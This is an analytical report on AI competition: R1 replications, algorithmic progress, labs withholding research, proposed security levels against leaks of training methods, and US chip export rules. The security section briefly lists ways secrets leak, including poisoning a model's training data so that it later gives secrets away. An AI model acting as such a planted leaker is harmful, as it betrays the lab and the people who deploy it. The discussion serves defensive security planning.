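DeepSeek released R1's weights and a report on its training in January 2025, and other groups began copying the training method within days. According to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), Hugging Face's Open-R1 project aimed to reproduce the whole pipeline in public. Other projects, such as TinyZero at Berkeley, tried to reproduce only the RL stage, cheaply and on small models.

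Zhang and colleagues collected the results up to May 2025. The table shows some of the scores on AIME 2024, the 30-problem mathematics contest.

| Model | Trained with RL from | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter test | Plain Qwen model | 47.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (StepFun) | Plain Qwen model | 48.1 |
| DAPO (ByteDance) | Plain Qwen model | 50.0 |
| VAPO (ByteDance) | Plain Qwen model | 60.4 |
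| Skywork-OR1 (Skywork) | Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 | 79.7 |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8 |

Several teams matched DeepSeek's result at this size within about 100 days. Most of their leads are one problem or less, but VAPO's is about four. Skywork's model scored as well as R1, but it started from a DeepSeek model that already scored 72.6, so most of its ability came from distillation rather than the published recipe.

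Attempts to copy DeepSeek's distilled models also had mixed results. One team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1.4 million examples written largely by R1, and it scored 72.7, against 72.6 for DeepSeek's own. Open-R1's 7-billion-parameter model also learned from R1's answers but scored only 36.7, against 55.5 for DeepSeek's model of the same size. DeepSeek had used a broader set of examples and probably different settings.

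The largest open replication in the survey had 72 billion parameters, far fewer than R1, so the replications don't show whether the report was enough to reproduce R1 itself. By May 2025 ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 had scored 86.7 and 85.7 on the same test. Both companies had the chips for full-sized training, but they had also done their own research on reasoning models, so it is unclear how much DeepSeek's work contributed to their results.

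Teams that copied DeepSeek's GRPO training method also improved it. GRPO averages the training signal over the tokens of each attempt, so a token in a 10,000-token attempt counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token attempt. A long wrong answer therefore gets a weaker correction per token than a short one, which can teach a model to write longer answers when it is wrong. Two teams, one of them at ByteDance, published ways to remove this bias, and DeepSeek could read those papers too.

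### How much measured progress was public

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress, including the growth rate used earlier, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper draws on more than 200 evaluations of language models on two standard text collections. Its central estimate of the halving time is 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

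This approach captures only reported results. It includes a laboratory's secret improvement only if the laboratory published a score for the resulting model. No study seems to have measured how much progress comes from published versus unpublished methods, but later work allows a rough check.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out how much known techniques, all of them public, contributed to the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho's team reported for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without each technique and extrapolated to larger ones. Together, the techniques accounted for a gain of about 3,360-fold. That is about 81 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale (log 3,360 / log 22,000), which suits gains that multiply.

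A factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained. Gundlach's team left out better ways of dividing text into tokens, worth perhaps 1.7-fold, and better selection of training data, worth up to threefold, because the estimates were too uncertain. These methods are also largely public, and together they could account for a factor of five. Published work can therefore explain most of the measured progress up to 2023, and unpublished methods need not have contributed much.

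The calculation is fragile because it extrapolates a long way, from Gundlach's scaling experiments on models with at most about 30 million parameters to frontier models. Gains also overlap, so several techniques whose separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold gave only 7.9-fold when the team combined them. Gundlach's team cites an argument that the 22,000-fold figure may be about ten times too high. All of these studies concern pretraining, so they miss gains from RL.

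The same study found that a technique's value can depend on how much compute a developer has. Compared with an LSTM, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. The team estimates a 77-fold advantage at the amount of compute in use in 2017. The switch to transformers and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 percent of the gains the team reconstructed, and both help more at larger scale. Chinchilla scaling is DeepMind's 2022 discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on.

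Sanderson and colleagues separate techniques in the same way but conclude instead that restricting chips can't stop all progress. Rotary position embeddings (a way to tell a model where each token sits in the text), a faster way of computing attention, and layer normalization helped even their small models, with a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. They also point to DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for a Llama 3.1 model of comparable quality from Meta, although differences in chips and data complicate the comparison.

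The two studies are compatible. A small laboratory can get a several-fold gain from published work, but only developers that can already train large models get gains equivalent to having tens or hundreds of times the compute. Published papers therefore help well-funded rivals stay near the frontier more than they help poorly funded ones reach it.

### What laboratories stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mixture of text it learned from. OpenAI left both out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, along with the hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Anthropic said the same month that it generally doesn't publish research that makes AI systems more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It continued to publish safety research.

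On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that some papers never came out. One researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

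DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the new process lets researchers know early what they can publish, according to *Shifting Tides* on joshuaberkowitz.us, a personal blog. But a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that would help its rivals most.

Companies across the industry now disclose less in their technical reports. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the university's 2026 AI Index, finds that frontier laboratories no longer report their models' parameter counts. Outsiders can still estimate training compute. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, describes a "blogification" of research, in which companies announce results in posts and reports instead of journals. He cares less about the format than about whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check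 its work, according to an article quoted by the blog Roughly Daily.

The same article cites a preprint that found Chinese companies consistently published more papers than American ones. Stanford HAI, which also counts researchers outside companies, reports that China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all published detailed reports on their main models. These reports also leave things out, most clearly DeepSeek's training data. But an American laboratory can learn much more about how DeepSeek trained R1 than DeepSeek can learn about GPT-4's training from the GPT-4 report.

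### Whether withholding papers slows rivals enough

The growth rate of effective compute, about fifteenfold a year, gives a rough idea of what a withheld paper is worth. If its method multiplies efficiency by g, a rival without it falls behind by:

months = 12 × log g / log 15

Withholding a method that improves efficiency by 10 percent gives its owner a lead of about 13 days. The lead is about three months for a method that halves the compute needed, and more than 13 months for a 20-fold gain, the size of the transformer's. Most of the techniques that Gundlach and colleagues tested individually gave less than a twofold gain, so withholding a typical paper gives a lead of weeks. An embargo only delays the rival's gain by six months. Nearly all the benefit comes from withholding the rare large advances.

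Laboratories can't easily tell in advance which papers will matter. Sanderson and colleagues note that some techniques bring significant benefits only at scales far larger than those where researchers first devised them. To withhold "Attention Is All You Need" in 2017, Google's managers would have had to recognize that a paper on machine translation would become the basis of a new industry. A broad embargo avoids this problem by delaying every paper that might matter, but it disadvantages researchers whose papers turn out not to.

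The main argument for publishing is that outsiders find mistakes. OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws advised developers to put too much of their compute into larger models and too little into more text. A 2022 DeepMind paper corrected this advice, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction improves efficiency about 3.7-fold at 2023 scale. If OpenAI had kept its work secret, it might have followed the bad advice for longer. The correction also helped every competitor, so an individual laboratory gains less from such corrections than the field does.

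Publication also helps safety researchers outside the companies, who can't test a method they have never seen. Anthropic publishes safety work and withholds the rest, but the line is hard to draw. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) presented its method partly as a step towards safer AI systems, and the method later helped turn language models into mass-market products.

Withholding some papers does little to slow a rival's research. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Withholding those papers mainly deprives customers and outside researchers of information about the products.

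Recruitment is the strongest commercial reason to publish. Researchers build their reputations on papers, and joshuaberkowitz.us reports frustration among current and former DeepMind staff. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company loses little by publishing and that its researchers take pride in seeing others follow their work. The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, is urging academics to publish openly instead of joining large technology companies. His companies benefit from public research. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers now build products on Chinese open models, and these developers benefit from public research too.

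A laboratory that forbids publication can also lose more than it protects, because a researcher who leaves in frustration takes her knowledge of the unpublished method to a competitor.

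## Unpublished methods that leak or are rediscovered

An AI lab can lose its best methods even if it doesn't publish them. An employee may talk too freely, an intruder may read the lab's files, or a rival may find the same method independently. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published what they call the first systematic roadmap for protecting such methods. They use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper.

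Unpublished methods include a company's private version of a well-known technique, but not public knowledge, weights or raw data. A stolen training recipe can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights give the thief only one model.

### Three kinds of insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights by the stage at which a laboratory uses them. Training insights shape the base model and include architectures such as the transformer, ways of cleaning data, and tricks that keep long runs stable. Post-training insights, such as learning from human preferences, improve a finished base model at low cost. Inference insights make a model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it, so the larger model answers sooner.

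Unlike a training recipe, a post-training or inference method can help a small team that has downloaded an open-weight model, so the RAND researchers suggest watching these methods closely. The team wouldn't become a frontier actor, but it could get more out of the model than the model's developer expected.

### What makes a method easy to lose

Four properties determine how easily an insight leaks, and two more determine how much it is worth to a rival.

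| Property | What it affects | Example of a high-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Ease of leaking | A tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain |
| Access | Ease of leaking | A technique that every engineer who runs the model must know |
| Medium | Ease of leaking | A recipe that exists in code, documents and people's memories |
| Observability | Ease of leaking | A method whose effects customers can see in the product |
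| Transferability | Value to a rival | A method that works on any model and any chip |
| Shelf life | Value to a rival | A method that others are unlikely to find or improve on for years |

Their size makes model weights harder to steal, but the most valuable insights often lack that protection. Drawing on examples and expert opinion rather than measurement, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer's attention mechanism changed the field, yet workshop participants said that an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. That example is enough to show that a laboratory can't assume its most important ideas will be easy to protect.

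Some insights are inherently hard to steal or reuse. A custom training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many to memorise, and a thief who copied it would still have to make it work on different machines. But the same recipe often exists in several forms, each with its own weak points, so the researchers don't try to match particular safeguards to particular kinds of insight.

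### How methods get out

The RAND team consulted 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. The team also interviewed eight experts at length. It listed 44 classes of attack, 38 of them from RAND's earlier study of weights. The experts judged whether each attack was feasible for each of the five classes of adversary that RAND uses for weight security. The team then converted their yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale.

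The experts considered human and process failures highly feasible for every class of adversary to exploit, such as exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, deceived staff, former employees, and compromised software from outside suppliers. Tampering with hardware before delivery was much harder for the weaker adversaries, because it takes physical access or a relationship with the manufacturer.

Workshop participants worried most about human intelligence, or getting information through people. Five of the six new classes of attack depend on people or on watching them work: former employees, elicitation (drawing out a secret in friendly conversation), surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later gives secrets away. Watching a screen for a few minutes might reveal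 a whole training trick, though it would hardly help anyone steal a terabyte of weights.

AI tools are another route for leaks. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may suggest code from a project that the engineer using it isn't allowed to open, without anyone intending to break the access rules.

Leaks through former employees are the hardest of these risks to detect. In 2025 the US Justice Department indicted a Chinese national who had worked for a large American technology company, accusing him of uploading its proprietary information before leaving to start his own company. Investigators can find records of uploads, but there is no such record when an employee leaves with a method in memory. Former employees may not realise that a method they know is secret, which is one reason hiring can spread methods without anyone breaking the law.

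The ratings are limited evidence. Only one of the 20 experts was listed as an AI researcher, and most of the others specialised in security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartmentalisation and doesn't contain them. A high rating means that an attack could work, not that it happens often. Nobody has published a count of how many methods leak from frontier laboratories.

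### A leak that needs no spy

Outsiders can learn about some methods just by looking at a product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of an insight that is easy to notice and reverse-engineer. Rivals can also infer parts of a model's architecture from its outputs, speed and test results, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

Knowing that something is possible saves a rival from spending its chips on the wrong ideas. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising research directions, one of which works, and can test one a month. If it tests them in random order, it finds the right one after this many months on average:

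average search = (number of directions + 1) / 2

With ten directions to try, a rival's search takes five and a half months. If a competitor's product rules out all but two, the search takes one and a half, so the rival saves four months without learning any technical details. It can also justify a larger budget, because its managers no longer have to wonder whether the research will produce anything.

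A company can hide this signal by keeping the model to itself, but then it can't earn money by selling it. Securing the weights doesn't help, because customers can still see what the model can do.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later, in January 2025. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, less than two problems ahead of o1, for which OpenAI reported 74.4 percent. The gap between the two releases is a rough measure of how long a visible breakthrough can stay exclusive, but DeepSeek may have started work before the announcement.

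In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI attributed o1's gains to large-scale RL on the model's reasoning traces. Two charts showed accuracy on AIME rising smoothly, one with training compute and the other with compute used for thinking before answering. A rival could conclude that the approach worked and that using more compute would probably help. OpenAI also published several examples of the reasoning.

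OpenAI's description of o1 left out the learning algorithm, the reward rules and the training tasks. In normal use, OpenAI showed customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, partly for "competitive advantage". Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers paid for reasoning tokens they couldn't see. Customers could still tell from the bill roughly how much the model reasoned on each request, which is a clue to how much computing the approach needs.

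DeepSeek used its own research to fill in much of what OpenAI had left out. It had published its GRPO method in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and it released a preview of a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, about ten weeks after the announcement. Ten weeks is very little time to start a research programme from nothing, so DeepSeek was probably already working on reasoning when o1 appeared.

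The best evidence of independent work is R1-Zero, the version trained by RL alone. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek placed no other constraints on the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches.

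R1-Zero still needed a strong starting point. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who explains that RL can push a correct answer to the top if the base model already ranks it among its 15 likeliest guesses. If a model solves a problem on 15.6 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in DeepSeek's groups of 16 is:

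1 − (1 − 0.156)^16 ≈ 93 percent

Training then almost always has a good attempt to reinforce. Some real problems are far harder for the model than the average suggests, but the calculation shows why the quality of DeepSeek's base model, V3-Base, mattered so much.

That base model is also where distillation is most likely to have helped. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3-Base was trained only on web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models. DeepSeek denies including such text deliberately. The base model may therefore have learned something from OpenAI's models without anyone at DeepSeek intending it.

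Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had used distillation to help train R1. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek later told the referees of the journal Nature, which published the R1 paper, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models. The denial is plausible, partly because OpenAI hid most of the reasoning that DeepSeek would have needed. But it doesn't cover the non-reasoning examples that DeepSeek reused from V3's fine-tuning data to train R1.

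Outsiders can't settle the question because DeepSeek hasn't released the training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary on the Nature publication, objects that the data is described opaquely and that the work is hard to reproduce. Other teams got good results from similar RL on smaller models, so DeepSeek's account of the method is credible, though its account of the data is unconfirmed.

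o1 most likely showed DeepSeek which line of research to expand, and DeepSeek's own staff most likely worked out the method. Text from American models probably improved the starting point, though by an unknown amount. It is also unknown how long R1 would have taken without o1. OpenAI had the method for some time before it announced o1, so its advantage lasted longer than four months. The secret ended in January 2025, when DeepSeek published its method. Scientific American quotes the view that almost all RL research on language models in 2025 may have drawn on R1 in some way.

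### What one leak is worth

Suppose a laboratory discovers a method that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. A rival has half as many chips, but its methods are otherwise equally good. The rival would find the new method on its own in six months.

Before the leak, the leader has twice the rival's chips and twice its efficiency, so it has four times the effective compute. A leak removes the efficiency gap and leaves only the difference in chips. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, as before, these gaps correspond to the following lags:

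| Situation | Gap in effective compute | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|
| The method stays secret | 4 times | 6.1 months |
| The method leaks | 2 times | 3.1 months |
| The rival finds the method itself after six months | 2 times | 3.1 months |

The leak cuts the rival's lag by three months, which moves it from just outside the six-month cut-off for frontier actors to inside it. The gain lasts only until the rival would have found the method anyway. Without the leak, a rival with 100,000 chips would have to rent another 100,000 to get the same effect, which would cost about $880 million for six months at $2 per chip-hour.

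How much a leak helps a rival depends on timing. If the rival's engineers need two months to build the method into their training software, they need that time with or without a leak, so the leak helps from about month two to month eight. A rival that starts its next big training run in month one might not benefit at all, while one that starts in month three could get a much better model. A leak that reveals the idea but not the settings takes longer to use.

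The rival's own resources matter just as much. If it has a twentieth of the leader's chips, the leak still saves it three months, but its lag falls only from 16.3 months to 13.3. A poorly equipped rival would need many such leaks to reach the frontier.

The value of the secret also depends heavily on the assumption that it would stay exclusive for six months. A subtle method that no product reveals might stay exclusive for two years, so a leak would give the rival four times as many months of benefit. Stealing a method that would be rediscovered within weeks would bring little benefit.

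### The five insight security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each meant to stop the same class of adversary as the weight security level with the same number. The levels are cumulative, and a laboratory needs suitable weight security before it adds measures for insights. The two levels don't have to match, so a laboratory might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks adversaries are more interested in the weights.

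The main measure against leaks is compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the methods their work requires. An intruder who gets into one compartment learns only part of what the laboratory knows.

| Level | How the laboratory separates information | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No separation | Monitoring of important machines |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures for leavers |
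| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names, access lists and logged transfers | Screening of new staff, no personal devices, no removable storage |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Shielded rooms, checks on leaving secure areas, travel rules |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments | Security clearance, no remote work, possibly on-site living quarters |

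The first two levels are close to ordinary good practice, and many frontier developers may already do much of what they require. ISL3 is more disruptive but resembles what defence contractors do. The experts largely agreed on the lower levels and on the need for compartments.

### What the top levels would do to research

The RAND study illustrates compartmentalisation with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a colleague's secret training recipe responds to different data mixtures. Without compartments, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves a copy on her laptop. At ISL2, the recipe's team leader gives her a summary that answers her question. At ISL3, an authorised colleague prepares the summary and sends it through a channel that records the transfer.

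At ISL4, two people must approve the request, and the summary carries a hidden mark identifying Dr Chen as its recipient. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrative staff who can't see the technical content pass on her request. Two researchers in another building write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff bring it to her on a storage device.

Each step improves security, but Dr Chen learns less. A summary answers her question, but she might have thought of a better one if she had read the full recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine insights from different areas, which makes ISL5's ban on working in several sensitive compartments particularly difficult. Compartments can also hide one team's failures from another, so both may waste chips on the same bad idea.

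Some ISL4 measures could interfere with research. Laboratories would plant slightly altered versions of recipes or settings to trace leaks. But small changes in settings can make a good training method perform badly, so a laboratory would have to keep its own staff from training a model with an altered copy. ISL4 also rules out coding assistants that send work to an outside company. A frontier laboratory could run its own model internally, but a smaller company that relies on someone else's model would lose a major tool.

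Staff would also face severe personal restrictions. At ISL4, they would have to report relationships that might expose them to pressure, seek approval for some foreign travel, and submit papers and posts on sensitive subjects for review. At ISL5, they could discuss insights only in approved areas and might have to live on site.

ISL5 would also limit the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single government. Half of the people on the leaked Meta list were reportedly from China. Some may be US citizens or able to get clearance, but the rule could keep a laboratory from assigning some of its best researchers to its most important work.

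### Whether the cost is worth paying

The workshop participants disagreed most about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive, but they differed over whether particular insights are valuable enough to justify the expense. Participants from the intelligence world mostly considered advanced physical protection essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or cost-effective.

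Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how much the top levels would slow research, but the growth rates used above allow a rough comparison. If security slows a laboratory's algorithmic progress by a fraction s, the laboratory loses this much of its lead each year:

months lost per year = 12 × s × log 3 / log 15 ≈ 4.9 × s

A 20 percent slowdown reduces a laboratory's lead by about one month a year. If rivals rediscover each method within six months, perfect secrecy adds at most about two and a half months of lead, the figure given earlier for methods six months out of date. The slowdown cancels that gain in two and a half years, or in ten years if the slowdown is only 5 percent.

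The comparison assumes that the slowdown is permanent and that leaks would otherwise give rivals every method at once. Real leaks are patchier, so secrecy is worth less than the comparison suggests. It could be worth more for methods that rivals would need much longer than six months to find. The result favours strict protection for a few methods that outsiders can't observe and are unlikely to discover soon, but gives a laboratory little reason to put all of its research under ISL5.

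Secrecy can prevent harm as well as preserve a lead over competitors. Some insights might help people without expertise develop dangerous weapons, and delaying their spread by even a few months could be worthwhile at a high commercial cost. Other insights improve medical reasoning, and keeping them secret would delay benefits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave open whether it is better to spread or restrict methods that improve AI in general. Their levels describe what is needed to protect an insight against a given adversary, but each laboratory decides which insights need that protection.

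A laboratory that thinks it might need ISL5 has to start paying for it before knowing whether it will ever discover a method dangerous enough to warrant that protection. Secure buildings, cleared staff and separate suppliers can take years to arrange, and some of them may need a government's help.

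## The compute every route still needs

A laboratory needs chips to train a model, whether it has learned a secret method, collected another model's answers, hired that model's builders or read every published paper. DeepSeek had strong researchers and good methods of its own, and the final training run for V3 still took 2.8 million chip-hours.

### The price of a place at the frontier

Meta's Prometheus data centre draws about a gigawatt. If an Nvidia H100 chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site that size could run about 700,000 of them. Meta plans to invest more than $100 billion in 2026, and Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years.

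Chinese developers make much smaller deals. Moonshot recently scrapped a $150 million agreement to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times that cites The Information. At $2 per chip-hour, that sum would rent about 8,600 H100s for a year, just over 1 percent of the number a gigawatt site could hold. Moonshot has other capacity, so this is only a rough guide to the gap.

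In autumn 2026 five American organisations had models at or near the top of the Artificial Analysis index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each either has very large data centres in its corporate group or has long contracts with a company that has them.

### Matching a fixed model

A rival might want to match one particular model, such as the best of December 2026, or to stay within six months of whatever is best. Matching a particular model takes less compute every year because algorithms and data improve.

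Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of:

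e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Each family has only four models, so k is very uncertain. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. The full range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model as good as V3 would need 78,000 chip-hours two years later. A cluster of 750 H100s could train it in just over four days, while training V3 on the same cluster would take five months.

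Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then measured how fast the requirement fell. The median drop was 16-fold a year, and his weighted average was about 60-fold. Individual results ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold.

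The last column below applies each estimate to a rival that has a tenth of the compute used for today's best model and never buys more.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range | Months until the rival matches today's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper, pretraining only | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 15 |
| Epoch AI newsletter's best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 12 |
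| Scher, median | 16 times | 2 to 30,000 between scores | 10 |
| Scher, overall guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 9 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 times | 2 to 30,000 between scores | 7 |

The guess of ten times comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also explains much of the disagreement. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the model itself, so if it learned from a stronger model, the benefit of the teacher's training looks like a gain in efficiency. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute.

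Ho's team excluded distilled models from their main estimate, as far as they could identify them, while Scher kept them. He argues that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones, so an estimate of catching up should include that help. His approach suits a rival that can still get a stronger model's answers, and Ho's is closer to the situation of one that can't. If distillation explained the whole difference between sixfold and 16-fold, cutting off the answers would add about five months to the wait in the table. Distillation probably explains only part of the difference, because Scher's data also include more gains from post-training.

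Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of Ho's 2025 paper, raised other objections in the comments on Scher's post. Developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Both would make catching up appear to need less compute than it does. Shah also suspected that the result depended on two inefficient early models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3. Scher removed them and still got 44-fold and 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. Their forecasts for one capability level over the year to September 2026 were fairly close, at 20-fold for Scher and about 13-fold for Shah.

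The speed of catching up matters most for abilities that are dangerous at a fixed level. Someone who wants a model that can build a complete cyberattack doesn't need the best model available. Epoch AI points out that, if progress is fast and methods spread easily, people without expertise could train models that help them make biological weapons soon after frontier models gain that ability. Chip limits would delay this but probably wouldn't prevent it.

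### Keeping up with a moving frontier

A rival that wants to stay near the frontier faces a target that also moves because the leader buys more chips. Its lag depends on the gap in effective compute and on how fast the frontier's effective compute grows:

lag in years = ln(gap) / ln(growth)

Suppose that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as before, and that a rival has a tenth of the leader's chips and equally good algorithms. The gap in effective compute is 10-fold, so the lag is ln(10) / ln(15) = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. If the rival's algorithms are a year old, the gap is 30-fold and the lag is about 15 months. Full access to the leader's methods, through hiring, leaks or papers, would therefore shorten that lag by about five months.

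| Rival's share of the leader's chips | Lag with current methods (months) | Lag with methods a year old (months) |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 | 8 |
| One quarter | 6 | 11 |
| One tenth | 10 | 15 |
| One hundredth | 20 | 25 |

To stay within six months of the leader, a rival needs about 26 percent of the leader's chips if it has the leader's current methods, and about 77 percent if its methods are a year old. Having the current methods cuts the chips it needs by about two-thirds, but a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would fall more than six months behind even with those methods.

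The total lag is not very sensitive to the growth rates. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, effective compute grows 50-fold a year. A rival with a tenth of the chips and current methods then trails by seven months, and one that also uses year-old methods trails by 14. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag from having fewer chips but lengthens the lag from using older methods, so the total barely changes.

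Those higher rates may not apply at the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of algorithmic progress, all between threefold and fourfold a year, including one from Dario Amodei. An older talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, puts the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year instead of fivefold. With fourfold compute growth and threefold algorithmic progress, the two lags are 11 and 16 months.

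### What the formula ignores

The formula assumes that a method helps equally at every scale. But the transformer and some other advances seem to help more with more compute, so a rival with few chips would gain less than five months from the leader's methods.

It also treats a company's chips as one pool. The leader uses many of its chips to serve customers, while a rival can put most of its own into one training run. Scattered chips are less useful than the formula implies because a large run needs them close together. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China has built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, but industry insiders consider them far from enough for training.

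The formula also leaves out distillation. Chinese models' measured lags of roughly four to eight months correspond to gaps in effective compute of about 2.5 to 6 times. If a laboratory's actual compute gap is much larger, training on outputs from American models may be making up some of the difference. The difference could also arise because the leader uses its chips for other work.

### Rented chips and the November rule

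The United States has required licences to ship H100s and similar chips to China since 2022, so Chinese companies have rented them in other countries, especially Malaysia. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites New York Times reporting that a US-based subsidiary of the Chinese company Inspur built about $3 billion worth of Blackwell servers for data centres in Southeast Asia. The data centres' operators rented capacity to Alibaba and ByteDance, among others.

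The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that remote access supplied 24 percent of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another 22 percent. Before the new rule, the institute projected that the remote share would reach a third by the end of 2027 (Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, an advisory firm, puts the remote share at roughly 30 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

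The US Commerce Department closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations a second, by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together, and access through a middleman also counts.

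The rule also covers chips already installed. Operators have 90 days to get a licence or drop the Chinese customers, and officials will consider applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with some exceptions. The same rule removed an export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, although the government had already said it wouldn't enforce that control.

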